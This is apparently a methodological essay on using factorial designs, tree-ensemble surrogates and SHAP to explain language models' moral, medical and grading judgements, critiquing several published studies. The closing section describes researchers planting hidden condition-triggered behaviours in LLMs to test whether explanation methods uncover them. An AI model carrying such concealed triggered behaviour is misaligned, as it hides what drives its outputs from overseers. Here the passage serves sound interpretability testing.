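A factorial design contains every combination of the features' values. If harm, intent and consent can each be present or absent, each plot has eight versions, four with harm and four without. Both groups contain the same plots, and intent and consent are equally common in each. A difference between the groups' average ratings therefore can't be due to intent, consent or some unnoticed property of the plot. It is the causal effect of harm on the target model's ratings, averaged over the stories in the design.

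*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) uses a factorial design to study what language models do when acting morally earns them less. In its simulation, MoralSim, the model plays a business person in one of two games, repeated over several simulated months. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model chooses between a moral option and a selfish one, which always pays more that month. In the public goods game, it decides how much of a required amount to pay, and both players then get back an equal share of the total.

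The researchers combined the two games with four contexts and two opponents, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, each with and without a risk of bankruptcy. One context is morally neutral, and the others concern users' privacy, environmentally safe products, and a contract to report earnings honestly. The researchers ran each of the 32 configurations five times with each of nine models. A model's morality score is the percentage of rounds in which it cooperated. In the public goods game, it is the average percentage of the required amount that the model paid. Across the three moral contexts, the average score ranged from 7.9 for Qwen3-235B to 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini.

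A full factorial design with twenty yes-or-no features would need more than a million versions. Han and colleagues instead drew each characteristic of their imaginary patients at random, independently of the others, which leaves almost no correlation between features in a sample of 20,000. In the kidney experiment, Black and white patients therefore had nearly the same mix of ages, sexes and blood results, so differences between the models' estimates for the two groups were effects of the stated race. GPT-4's adjustment of 15.3% for Black patients was close to the 15.9% in the official kidney equation of 2009, which suggests that the model had learned the old equation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's adjustment was larger, at 22.7%.

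Such effects are causal only for the prompts in the design, and changing one feature can change others. In MoralSim, most models behaved most morally in the contract context. But the two players are business partners in that context and competitors in the other moral contexts, so their relationship, rather than the contract, may be the cause. The two games also differ in more than their payoffs. Only the prisoner's dilemma spells out the selfish option, and only the public goods game allows partial payments. When Backmann and colleagues counted only full payments as moral, GPT-4o's score in the public goods game fell markedly, but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed.

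The size of a feature's effect also depends on the range of its values. In Han and colleagues' regressions for heart disease, the coefficient for waist-hip ratio was nine times as large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as for GPT-4. But even Claude's coefficient of 3.948 changes the predicted risk by only half a percentage point between ratios of 0.80 and 0.93, the range for the middle half of people in the UK Biobank.

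Backmann and colleagues tested the effect of wording with three paraphrases of two configurations on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The morality scores moved by an average of 1.8 points. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the score was already 100 or close to zero in three of the four original cases. Nearly uniform behaviour is less likely to change with the wording than behaviour that is more evenly split.

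### What a tree ensemble adds

In a balanced design with yes-or-no features, simple averages give most of the information in a SHAP bar chart. Across the eight stories in the worked example, the average rating is 6 with harm and 2.5 without it, a difference of 3.5. Harm's mean absolute SHAP value is 1.75, half that difference. The same is true of intent (a difference of 2 and a value of 1.00) and consent (1.5 and 0.75). The value is exactly half the difference whenever a feature's SHAP values have the same sign in every story where it is present.

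The match does not hold when a feature's effect changes sign between cases, as with the apology that makes an accident seem 2 points less wrong and a deliberate act 2 points worse. If accidents and deliberate acts are equally common, the average rating is the same with and without an apology, but the apology's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5.

GPT-4o showed a reversal of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma:

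| Context | Bankruptcy risk | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | no | 100 | 7 |
| Contract | yes | 60 | 12 |
| Privacy | no | 40 | 75 |
| Privacy | yes | 20 | 47 |

GPT-4o reported its earnings honestly far more often to an honest partner than to a dishonest one, but it respected users' privacy more often when its competitor violated it. The table of averages for each context shows these effects without a surrogate model. Averaging over both contexts would hide much of them, and permutation importance would not show their direction.

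Backmann and colleagues fitted a random forest of 100 trees to each model's scores as a surrogate. The held-out R² ranged from 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B. Part of this gap is due to noise. The means and standard deviations they published for each configuration imply that about half of the variance in Llama's scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, compared with about 8% for DeepSeek-R1. The highest R² a surrogate could reach is therefore about 0.50 for Llama and 0.92 for DeepSeek-R1, so Llama's forest captured only about half of the predictable variance.

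A simpler surrogate that predicts each run from the average of the other four runs of its configuration might have done better. Its R² would be about 0.38 for Llama and 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1, in both cases higher than the forest's. The comparison is fair only if the forests could train on other runs of the configurations in the test set, and Backmann and colleagues don't say whether their cross-validation allowed this. If it didn't, the forests had the harder task of predicting configurations that weren't in their training data.

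Averages work well here because there are only 32 configurations with five runs each. With thousands of configurations and few runs of each, the averages are too noisy, and a surrogate has to combine information from similar prompts. A regression does this by assuming a formula. Its coefficients are easy to read and have standard confidence intervals, but the researcher has to decide in advance which interactions to include, and ten features have 45 possible pairs and 120 triples.

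Han and colleagues' experiment on lung function shows how a single coefficient can hide a difference between groups. They fitted separate regressions for men and women, so the effect of race could differ by sex. GPT-4's estimates of lung capacity were 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for white men, but 0.162 litres lower for Black women than for white women. With equal numbers of men and women, a single regression with one coefficient for race would have given a gap of about 0.09 litres for both sexes. A tree ensemble could have found the difference even if nobody had suspected it beforehand.

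A linear formula can also fail at the edges of the data. The surrogates for heart disease explained between 68% and 88% of the variance in the language models' estimates. But the coefficients for GPT-4 give a healthy 45-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 120/80 a ten-year risk of about −7%, an answer GPT-4 is unlikely to have given. A random forest's predictions are averages of the target's scores, so they cannot fall outside the range of those scores.

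In the kidney experiment, the language models' estimates clustered around particular values, while the surrogates' predictions were spread smoothly. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage of the surrogates because they consider the smoother predictions more reliable. But it also makes the surrogates less faithful to the language models, which is a drawback when the goal is to explain those models. The researchers also applied SHAP to their heart-disease regressions. For a linear model, SHAP presents the regression patient by patient but adds no information beyond the coefficients.

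### Shares of an unknown total

The case for trees is strongest in a design like that of Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026). *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* tests models that accept both text and images, using a program called Moral Dilemma Simulation that generates dilemmas as descriptions and as cartoon-like scenes. Most of the 84,240 prompts vary one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how two characteristics of a person combine. To study interactions, the paper uses a separate set of trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is heading for one or more people and the model has to say whether it would press a button that diverts the trolley towards someone else.

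The person at the button and the people on each track can be Black or white, male or female, and of high or low occupational status, which makes eight profiles for each of the three parties. The ratio of lives sacrificed to lives saved is 1:1, 1:2, 1:5 or 1:10. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 2,048 configurations, and the researchers generated five samples of each. They tested LLaVA-v1.6-34B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Llama-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three modes. The model receives the description as text in text mode, and an image of the scene with the description written on it in image mode. In caption mode, it first describes the image in words and then answers from that caption.

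The researchers trained tree ensembles to predict each model's answers, computed SHAP interaction values, and divided their total among the numbers of lives, the characters' attributes, and a general bias towards acting or not acting. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the numbers accounted for about 22% of the total with captions and less than 5% with images, while the attributes' share rose from 58% to 95%. That leaves about 20% for the general bias with captions and almost nothing with images. The paper shows the other shares only as bars in a chart, but it reports that numbers and general bias both had substantial shares for text prompts. Yang and colleagues conclude that images suppress reasoning about numbers and amplify demographic bias.

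This conclusion depends on the surrogates' accuracy, which the paper does not report. Appendix B.7 describes training four kinds of tree ensemble and choosing the random forest for its "high fidelity and stability on test data", but gives no figure. The main text instead calls the surrogates gradient-boosted trees. Without an accuracy figure and a baseline, a reader can't tell whether the 95% describes most of Qwen's behaviour or a small predictable part of it.

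Even with an accurate surrogate, the rise in the attributes' share would not show whether demographic bias grew or shrank, because the share also rises when everything else matters less. With captions, attributes have a 58% share. If their influence stayed at 58 units while that of everything else fell from 42 to 3, their share would rise to 58/61, or 95%. The same paper has evidence that the influence of attributes declined. When the researchers varied one characteristic at a time, preferences between demographic groups were strong in text and fell towards zero with images in almost every category. The two results come from different dilemmas and may both be right.

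The number of features also affects the shares. There are nine character attributes, three for each party, and one ratio. These ten features have 55 main effects and pairwise interactions, 45 of which involve only character attributes. If a surrogate had learned only chance patterns, spread evenly over these effects, the attributes would have a share of about 82%. The researchers could have tested for this by shuffling the model's answers, retraining the surrogate and comparing the shares. Trees that fit noise tend to produce interactions, so chance patterns could also contribute to the finding that interactions between the attributes of different characters doubled in strength for Qwen3-VL-32B, from about 0.20 with captions to 0.40 with images.

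The share for general bias is also hard to interpret, because a tendency to press the button in every case would appear in the average prediction and not in any SHAP value. The appendix doesn't explain how the researchers converted that tendency into a share.

Two of the models may also have misread the prompts. When asked to copy out the text in the trolley images, GPT-4o-mini produced output with 67% similarity to the original, and Llama-3.2-90B 84%, partly because refusals counted as failures. If a model misreads the number of people, that number will have less influence on its judgements for reasons unrelated to the model's values. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.6%, so misreading doesn't explain its result.

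The claim about numbers has better support, from simple averages that didn't require a surrogate. In a separate set of dilemmas, Yang and colleagues varied only the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed. With text and captions, Llama-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one life for every ten sacrificed, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten for every one sacrificed. With images, it acted between 30% and 35% of the time at every ratio. Qwen3-VL-8B also became much less sensitive to the ratio with images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash remained about as sensitive as before.

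Backmann and colleagues did report R², but they too scaled their importances to add up to 100% for each model. The table compares the game's share of the total with its actual effect, the average score in the public goods game minus that in the prisoner's dilemma, calculated from the published averages:

| Model | Held-out R² | Game's share of importance | Effect of the game, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
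| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.87 | 31.3% | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 23.6% | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 28.3% | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 61.9% | 45 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 36.3% | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 25.5% | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 34.3% | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.46 | 27.7% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 52.5% | 39 |

The game's share is almost the same for o3-mini and Qwen3-235B, but its effect on o3-mini is about four times as large. Qwen3-235B behaved selfishly nearly everywhere, so its behaviour varied little, and the game accounts for about a third of that small variation.

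For Llama-3.3-70B, the game explains only about 26% of the variance in the model's behaviour, although it receives 52.5% of the importance. In a balanced design, a difference of D points between two halves accounts for D²/4 of the variance. For Llama this is 38.9²/4, or about 378, out of a total variance of about 1,430. The whole forest explained no more than this, and the other factors added nothing visible to its accuracy on held-out runs. They still receive nearly half of the importance because the scores are scaled to add up to 100%.

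Multiplying the share by R² does not give the right number, since 52.5% of 0.26 is only 14%. Permutation importances don't divide up the explained variance, because an interaction counts towards every feature involved in it. For Llama, the risk of bankruptcy had an importance of −3.0%, meaning that shuffling its values made the predictions slightly better.

The importance scores for the contexts are also flawed. The forest represents the four contexts with three yes-or-no columns, one for each moral context. Although the factors in a factorial design are independent, these columns depend on each other because they encode the same factor. Shuffling one column at a time therefore creates rows in which a game is about both privacy and a contract, or about neither when it should be about one.

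### Weights and strict priorities

A share also can't show whether a feature merely counts for a lot or can never be outweighed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) illustrates the difference, although it doesn't use surrogates of language models. The study asked language models which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy apart from their kidneys or in remission from skin cancer, which makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. The researchers gave each model all 28 pairs in 30 separate runs and compared the results with the choices of 289 people.

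One study simply counted how often each patient profile was chosen. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but could prefer the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age and health.

Suppose a model always chooses the younger patient, uses drinking to decide between patients of the same age, and uses health only if they match on both. Age then decides 16 of the 28 pairs, drinking 8 and health 4. A global attribution would credit all three features but would not show that age always wins. A second model might give 4 points for youth, 3 for light drinking and 2 for good health, and choose the patient with more points. The two models disagree about only one pair, a young heavy drinker who has had cancer against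 an old, healthy light drinker, so only that pair shows whether age can be outweighed. A surrogate that used one model's rule to predict the other's choices would still reproduce 27 of the 28, a fidelity of 96%.

This is practical because the models' answers vary little. Dickerson and colleagues put a related set of 14 choices to each model 60 times, and the less common answer made up between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's responses, compared with 17.3% of people's. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. Each model's earlier choices stayed in the conversation, which may have made its answers more consistent than they would be with separate prompts. The study trained a decision tree on people's choices rather than the models', and the tree correctly predicted 77.6% of the choices held out from training.

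When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most of the scenarios, but the language models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models. This suggests that the low variation did not come only from forcing a choice between two patients.

### Influences outside the table

The features discussed so far either might reasonably matter to the decision or would count as biases if they influenced it. Judgements can also depend on details that nobody would think to code. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) were inspired by psychological experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful. They collected 30 short narratives and 30 images with no bearing on any dilemma, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A pleasant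 narrative might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a bad smell. They placed each narrative or image before many moral questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

The experiments measured how narratives affected the probabilities that Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 gave to each answer. In dilemmas where both actions broke a moral rule, the narratives changed the probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. When one action was clearly right, unpleasant narratives reduced Llama's probability of choosing it by an average of 30 points. In a test that asked whether everyday actions were good, acceptable or wrong, unpleasant narratives raised Gemma's probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points.

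The narrative's mood is only part of the explanation. In the clear-cut cases, no model was more than about 9 points less likely to choose the right action after an unpleasant narrative than after a neutral one. At least 20 points of Llama's 30-point shift must therefore come from adding a narrative, whatever its mood. Mood had a larger effect on Gemma's harsher verdicts, which were 53 points more likely after unpleasant narratives than after neutral ones. In longer stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the probabilities also shifted by up to 28 points, but in no consistent direction across the models.

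A surrogate with columns only for harm, intent and consent would miss all of this, and its fidelity might not reveal the problem. Suppose the moral features account for a variance of 2 in the ratings, an irrelevant opening passage accounts for 1, and noise accounts for 1. If the passages vary at random between prompts, the surrogate can reach an R² of at most 2/4 = 0.50. Scoring each prompt several times gives a noise ceiling of 3/4 = 0.75, and the gap shows that a feature is missing. If every prompt begins with the same passage, the passage adds no variance, so the surrogate can reach the noise ceiling, which is now 2/3, and no gap reveals the missing feature. The passage may still have made every rating harsher or changed how much the other features count.

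Randomising the context is therefore safer than holding it constant, even if it lowers R². Yang and colleagues randomised the scenery and the characters' positions, mainly to stop models from responding to one particular layout. Random variation keeps effects of the context from being mistaken for effects of the moral features. Measuring the context's own effect also requires a column in the table, such as one recording which passage came first or whether there was one.

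The size of these effects in stronger models is uncertain. GPT-4.1 was consistently less affected than the three small models, but in the model families that Shaw and colleagues compared, larger versions were only slightly less sensitive on average, and some were more sensitive than smaller ones. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and it increased the effect for Gemma and Llama. In a smaller test, letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering made little difference. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate, who appeared only in the irrelevant narrative.

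## Studies of scores given to existing texts

Many of the texts that language models grade, such as school essays and exam answers, were written before anyone decided to study the grades. A researcher can choose which texts to analyse but can't vary their features independently, so the analysis lacks the main safeguard of a factorial design.

The features are correlated, which makes attribution difficult. A pupil with a lot to say tends to write more sentences, use more varied words and connect ideas better. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports that one human rater's scores correlated 0.74 with the length of school essays. The rater may not have rewarded length itself, because length is correlated with most other things a rater might reward. As with harm and intent in the stories, surrogates with equal fidelity can give different amounts of credit to the same features.

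A missing feature is also harder to notice. Suppose a model's scores depend only on the quality of the argument, which the feature table leaves out but which correlates 0.7 with length. A surrogate with only a length column would reach an R² of 0.7² = 0.49 and attribute all of it to length, whereas in a factorial design its R² would be zero. A dozen columns that each correlate with quality could bring R² close to 1, even if none of them affected the scores. Since nobody can list every property of an essay, high fidelity is weaker evidence that the listed features affect the scores than it would be in a designed experiment.

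The attributions show which properties are associated with high scores in one collection of texts, but not how a pupil's score would change if the pupil added a paragraph. An advantage of these studies is that they use texts that people actually want graded, whereas results from invented dilemmas or cover letters may not carry over to real ones.

### Six models that score school essays

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) studied responses to three writing prompts by pupils in grades 6 and 8, with about 12,700 responses per prompt. Human raters had given each response one score for Expression (development, organisation and style) and another for Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). The researchers trained six DeBERTa models, one for each combination of prompt and trait, to reproduce the human scores. DeBERTa is a small language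 model that, after such training, reads a text and outputs a number. Unlike a chat model, it doesn't follow written instructions. The models' agreement with the human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from about 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

For the explanations, Hemenway and Wolfe trained surrogates on DeBERTa's predictions instead of the human scores. A scorer like DeBERTa normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the noise ceiling is 1.

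The surrogates used 61 features, which programs computed from the responses. They included sentence length, variety of vocabulary, readability, connecting words, punctuation errors and composites of simpler features. Many of the features are cruder than their names suggest. "Average word frequency" is the average length of the words and uses no data on how common they are. A word counts as sophisticated if it appears on a list or has more than eight letters. "Word-form consistency" is the share of words that match their dictionary form, so "she walk home" gets a higher value than "she walks home".

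The researchers compared four ways of using these features to reproduce DeBERTa's scores:

| Approach | Inputs to the surrogate | R² across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven groups | Averages of the features in six groups chosen in advance | 0.33–0.57 |
| Hierarchical clusters | Averages of the features in three to ten clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Exploratory factor analysis | Up to eight factors estimated from the correlations | 0.43–0.86 |
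| Random forest | All 61 features separately | 0.81–0.95 |

Hemenway and Wolfe used the groups, clusters and factors as predictors in separate linear regressions, and measured R² on the same responses they had used to fit them. They tested the forests, which had 100 trees each, on the 20% of responses held out from training. Although this was a harder test, the forests still had the highest R² for all six models, so they interpreted only the forests. The theory-driven groups would have been easier to explain to a teacher, but a surrogate that reproduces a third of the variance is weak evidence about the model it imitates.

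The forests could learn thresholds and interactions, but they also had the separate features, while the regressions had only summaries. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the surrogate had to be made of trees. Hemenway and Wolfe say they can't tell which advantage mattered. An ordinary regression on all 61 features, which they don't report, would have helped to separate the effects of the two.

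The averages may also have been unusually poor summaries. The clustering method treats two features as similar if they are strongly correlated in either direction, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the sign of any feature before averaging. Two features with a strong negative correlation would then largely cancel out. The theory-driven group for fluency and readability appears to have the same problem, since one of its readability formulas gives higher numbers to easier texts and another gives higher numbers to harder ones.

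### The leading features

Hemenway and Wolfe computed interventional SHAP values for the test responses, with up to 500 training responses as the background, and ranked the features by mean absolute value. A composite feature called cohesion strength ranked first for all six models. Response completeness was consistently among the leading features, and cohesion efficiency, another composite, was often among them too.

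The features measure something simpler than the well-connected, fully developed writing that their names suggest the models reward. Response completeness depends only on the number of sentences and reaches its maximum at five, so five weak sentences score as high as twenty good ones. Cohesion strength combines the number of sentences with the share of words that neighbouring sentences have in common. Its high rank could come mostly from the number of sentences, which would make it largely a measure of length.

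A composite can also outrank the features it combines simply because a tree tests one column at a time. A column that already combines word overlap with the number of sentences lets the tree do in one test what would otherwise take several. Hemenway and Wolfe warn that a composite's importance doesn't mean DeBERTa computes anything like it. One could remove the composites and retrain the forests. If fidelity hardly changed, the new ranking would describe DeBERTa's scores about as well and be easier to interpret.

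The rankings for the two traits were very similar. Across the three prompts, 17, 15 and 18 of the 20 leading features for Expression were also among the 20 leading features for Conventions. Two random sets of 20 from 61 features would share six or seven on average. The overlap is probably high because pupils who express themselves well also tend to write correctly, so DeBERTa's scores for the two traits rise and fall together. Surrogates trained on similar scores will rank features similarly. The paper doesn't report the correlation between the two sets of scores, which would help to show whether the overlap needs further explanation.

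The traits differed more in how heavily the forests weighted the features they shared. For Expression, the forests gave relatively more weight to lexical precision, analytical sophistication and expressive range, which are composites based largely on vocabulary. For Conventions, they gave more to clause length, readability and control of sentence structure. Hemenway and Wolfe compared the SHAP values without rescaling them, so a trait whose scores vary more would tend to have larger values for all features. This difference in scale can't explain the whole pattern, because some features had larger values for Expression and others for Conventions.

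### The match with the rubric

A testing company needs to know whether a model rewards the qualities that its rubric, the official scoring guide, asks for. Before calculating the match, one researcher listed the features that represented each part of the rubric. The match is then the share of importance that belongs to listed features:

$$A = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} I_j}{\sum_{j \in T} I_j}$$

Here T is the set of the top 15 features, M is the subset of T on the researcher's list for that trait, and I is a feature's mean absolute SHAP value. The match was 90% to 95% for Expression and 12% to 18% for Conventions.

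The lists alone could produce this large gap between two traits with such similar rankings. Suppose the surrogates for both traits were identical, with 70% of the importance on cohesion and completeness, 15% on vocabulary and 15% on sentence control. If the Expression list contained cohesion, completeness and vocabulary, and the Conventions list only sentence control, the matches would be 85% and 15%. In the study, cohesion strength counted towards the match for Expression, while cohesion and completeness remained prominent for Conventions but did not match its rubric. The figure for Expression is also high partly because the researchers had designed several composites with the rubric in mind.

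Hemenway and Wolfe offer three explanations for the low figure and say that their data can't distinguish them. The first is that the features measure mechanics too poorly. The grammar check covers only certain subject-verb agreement errors, and none of the mechanics features described in the paper counts spelling mistakes. The second is that the researcher's list left out legitimate links between features and the rubric. The third is that DeBERTa's Conventions scores really do depend on broad qualities such as cohesion and completeness.

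The forests reproduced at least 81% of the variance in the scores, so any aspect of mechanics that none of the 61 features can predict accounts for at most 19%. But pupils who spell badly may also write short, loosely connected responses. A forest could then predict the effect of spelling from cohesion, and that effect would be wrongly attributed to cohesion.

If DeBERTa does reward completeness when scoring Conventions, it may have learned this from the human scores it was trained to reproduce. Training a forest on the human scores, with the same features, would show whether completeness is also associated with higher human scores for Conventions.

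Each explanation can be tested differently. Hemenway and Wolfe recommend better measures of spelling, punctuation and grammar, which would show whether some of the importance now attributed to cohesion belongs to mechanics. A second researcher could draw up the lists independently. Researchers could also test whether DeBERTa itself responds to mechanics by adding errors to a response without changing its number of sentences, then scoring it again. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) used a related check on scores for teaching quality, deleting sentences from classroom transcripts. Until someone runs such tests, the low figure is a reason to investigate the Conventions models but not evidence that they are invalid. Hemenway and Wolfe interpret it the same way.

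### Trained scorers and chat models

The six DeBERTa models were trained on thousands of human scores for the same prompts. A chat model that receives only a rubric and an essay has had no such training and may weight the features differently.

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested this kind of grading with six models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, on 5,269 existing essays. They compared the scores with essay length, readability and language errors without using a surrogate model. The chat models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did, and longer essays with minor errors lower. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* reports a similar difference for Qwen on 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. Qwen's overall scores were highly consistent with the human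 scores, but Qwen gave more weight to accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex syntax. The human raters tolerated minor errors and put more emphasis on content and presentation.

A surrogate of a chat model might therefore assign more importance to language errors than Hemenway and Wolfe's forests did. Their method would work unchanged on a chat model, though the scores would be noisier. But their ranking of features applies only to the DeBERTa models they trained.

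### Explaining agreement between raters

SHAP explains whatever the tree ensemble learned to predict, which in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) was the agreement between raters rather than a language model's score. The study used 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine, each rated by two to five people on a detailed rubric. The researchers replaced one human rater at a time with a language model and recalculated the group's agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They tested 15 open models with many prompts. For 91 of 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt maintained or raised agreement, but about 85% of the replacements lowered it.

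To find out what affected agreement, they trained gradient-boosted trees to predict alpha from 33 features, including the task, the criterion, the type of prompt, the model's name and size, the number of tokens it processed, and which human it replaced. The trees reached an R² of 0.73 in cross-validation. A second ensemble predicted whether agreement would be at least as high after the model replaced a human. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for always giving the more common answer. Model size and the token counts had the largest SHAP values.

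Each row in this table describes an experimental setup rather than a student's answer. The table has no column for the length of the answer or the quality of its argument, so the attributions can't show why any answer got its score. Two models' scores could match the human raters' scores equally well even if the models responded to different properties of the answers.

The ranking may be misleading even as an account of agreement. Baumartz and colleagues also calculated plain correlations with alpha, which were only 0.23 for model size and 0.17 for the number of tokens, and they note that these effects are weaker than the SHAP analysis suggested. One possible reason is that trees can use a number to identify a particular model. Only one model had 120 billion parameters, so a tree that separates this value from the rest learns how well that model did, and the SHAP analysis attributes the result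 to size. The paper also doesn't mention keeping all the rows for each model in the same cross-validation fold. The R² of 0.73 may therefore be a poor guide to how well the trees would predict the agreement of a model that wasn't in their training data.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better grading. In a task about saving energy, the human raters' alpha was only 0.035 on whether an answer reached a clear conclusion, apparently because one rater judged differently from the others. Replacing a rater with a language model raised alpha to 0.471 in the best case, but some of this rise may have come from removing the unusual rater rather than from adding the model. Baumartz and colleagues also point out that a model that graded more accurately than the humans would lower the agreement. Their analysis can help in choosing a model and prompt that will agree with a particular group of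 raters, but it doesn't identify what raises the model's scores.

### Modelling the task

Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 programming problems from the website LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. Its labels matched LeetCode's for 37.75% of the problems. The researchers also used LightGBM to train an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees, whose labels matched LeetCode's 86% of the time. SHAP values showed that the ensemble relied heavily on the maximum input size and on the acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that were correct.

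These SHAP values explain a tree ensemble that learned the task from LeetCode's labels. They do not explain GPT-4o's labels, even though the paper is about language models as judges. The ensemble would also be a poor surrogate for GPT-4o. If both accuracy figures refer to the same problems, the two can agree on at most the 37.75% of problems where GPT-4o is right plus the 14% where the ensemble is wrong, so the ensemble's fidelity to GPT-4o is below 52%.

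The ensemble and GPT-4o also received different information. Tabib and Deedar removed the numeric data from GPT-4o's prompts or paraphrased it so that the model couldn't easily read it as numbers. They conclude that GPT-4o often overlooks numeric cues, but its prompts didn't include some of those cues, such as the acceptance rate. A fairer comparison would train the ensemble on the text alone, or give GPT-4o the numbers.

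The labels are more informative about the judge. GPT-4o labelled 321 of the 385 hard problems easy, 43 medium and 21 hard. When asked to write 385 new hard problems and then label them, it labelled 384 medium. A surrogate for this second set of labels would have almost nothing to explain, since always predicting "medium" would be right 99.7% of the time.

A researcher could train a second ensemble on GPT-4o's labels for the original problems and compare it with the one trained on LeetCode's labels. If a feature mattered much more in the LeetCode ensemble, GPT-4o may underweight it, provided that the feature was in GPT-4o's prompt. The published SHAP values cover only the LeetCode ensemble.

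### Predicting how readers react

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two versions of GPT-3.5. Some scenarios were moral dilemmas and others were everyday choices, such as when to buy a computer. Each answer was a yes-or-no verdict with a written justification. Another 230 people then read a selection of the answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it.

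The researchers trained random forests on the words in the justifications to predict who had written the text, who the reader thought had written it, and whether the reader agreed. They then applied SHAP to the forests. None of the forests was trained to predict the language model's moral verdict.

The SHAP values therefore describe GPT-3.5's style and its readers' reactions. The word "appropriate" was a strong sign of machine-written text, because the questions asked whether an action was appropriate and GPT-3.5 often repeated that wording. Words such as "additionally" and "reason" led readers to suspect an AI. Words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement. Some of these words may simply have identified the scenario. Justifications often mentioned saving lives when the dilemma required the decision-maker to harm someone directly, and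 readers tended to reject the sacrifice in those cases.

The predictions were also only moderately accurate. Garcia and colleagues report that the forests performed about as well as fine-tuned language models, which predicted readers' agreement from the justifications with 63% accuracy.

The study's findings about GPT-3.5's moral judgements come directly from the model's verdicts and did not require a surrogate. Both versions approved of sacrificing one person to save several much more often when the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar, than when it was direct, such as pushing someone off a bridge. The difference was larger for the newer version.

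The same forests could not have explained the verdicts even if the researchers had trained them to predict yes or no. The words in a justification are part of the model's answer, and a text that begins "Yes, it is appropriate" already states the verdict. A forest could predict such verdicts almost perfectly without showing what in the scenario led to them. To explain the verdicts, the features would have to describe the scenarios, such as how many people die and whether the harm is direct.

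## Tests in which the cause of the judgement was planted

Hemenway and Wolfe found that cohesion ranked first in their surrogates of essay scores, but they couldn't check this ranking against a record of what drove DeBERTa's scores. Studies of ordinary language models nearly always have this problem. High fidelity doesn't solve it, because a surrogate can reach an R² of 0.96 while attributing to intent an effect that is due to harm. To tell whether an attribution is right, a researcher has to know the cause beforehand. One way to know it is to plant it. The researcher makes a language model behave in a certain way under a certain condition, gives the explanation method only the inputs and outputs, and checks whether the method identifies the condition.

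### Three planted behaviours

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, ran such a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The models wrote explanations of topics in climate action, health and gender equality, such as air pollution or child marriage. Each model supplied its own topics, between 4,180 and 10,544 in total. The features were the model's ratings of each topic, from 1 to 5, on eleven properties, including how common and how controversial the topic is, how positively people write about it online, and how many disciplines it spans.

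Each explanation was represented by seven numbers. Programs measured its length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity. The same language model scored it for slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification.

To plant a behaviour, Sovrano wrote a program that looked up a topic's ratings and sent the model an extra instruction if they met a condition:

| Behaviour | Condition | Instruction |
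|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Commonality 4 or lower | Explain in one sentence (otherwise at length) |
| Conjunction | Commonality 2 or lower and positivity 3 or higher | Write several paragraphs |
| | Positivity 4 or higher | Use a subjective, sceptical tone |
| Disconnected rule | Both conditions of the conjunction | As above |
| | Interdisciplinarity 1, 3 or 5 | Use convoluted language |

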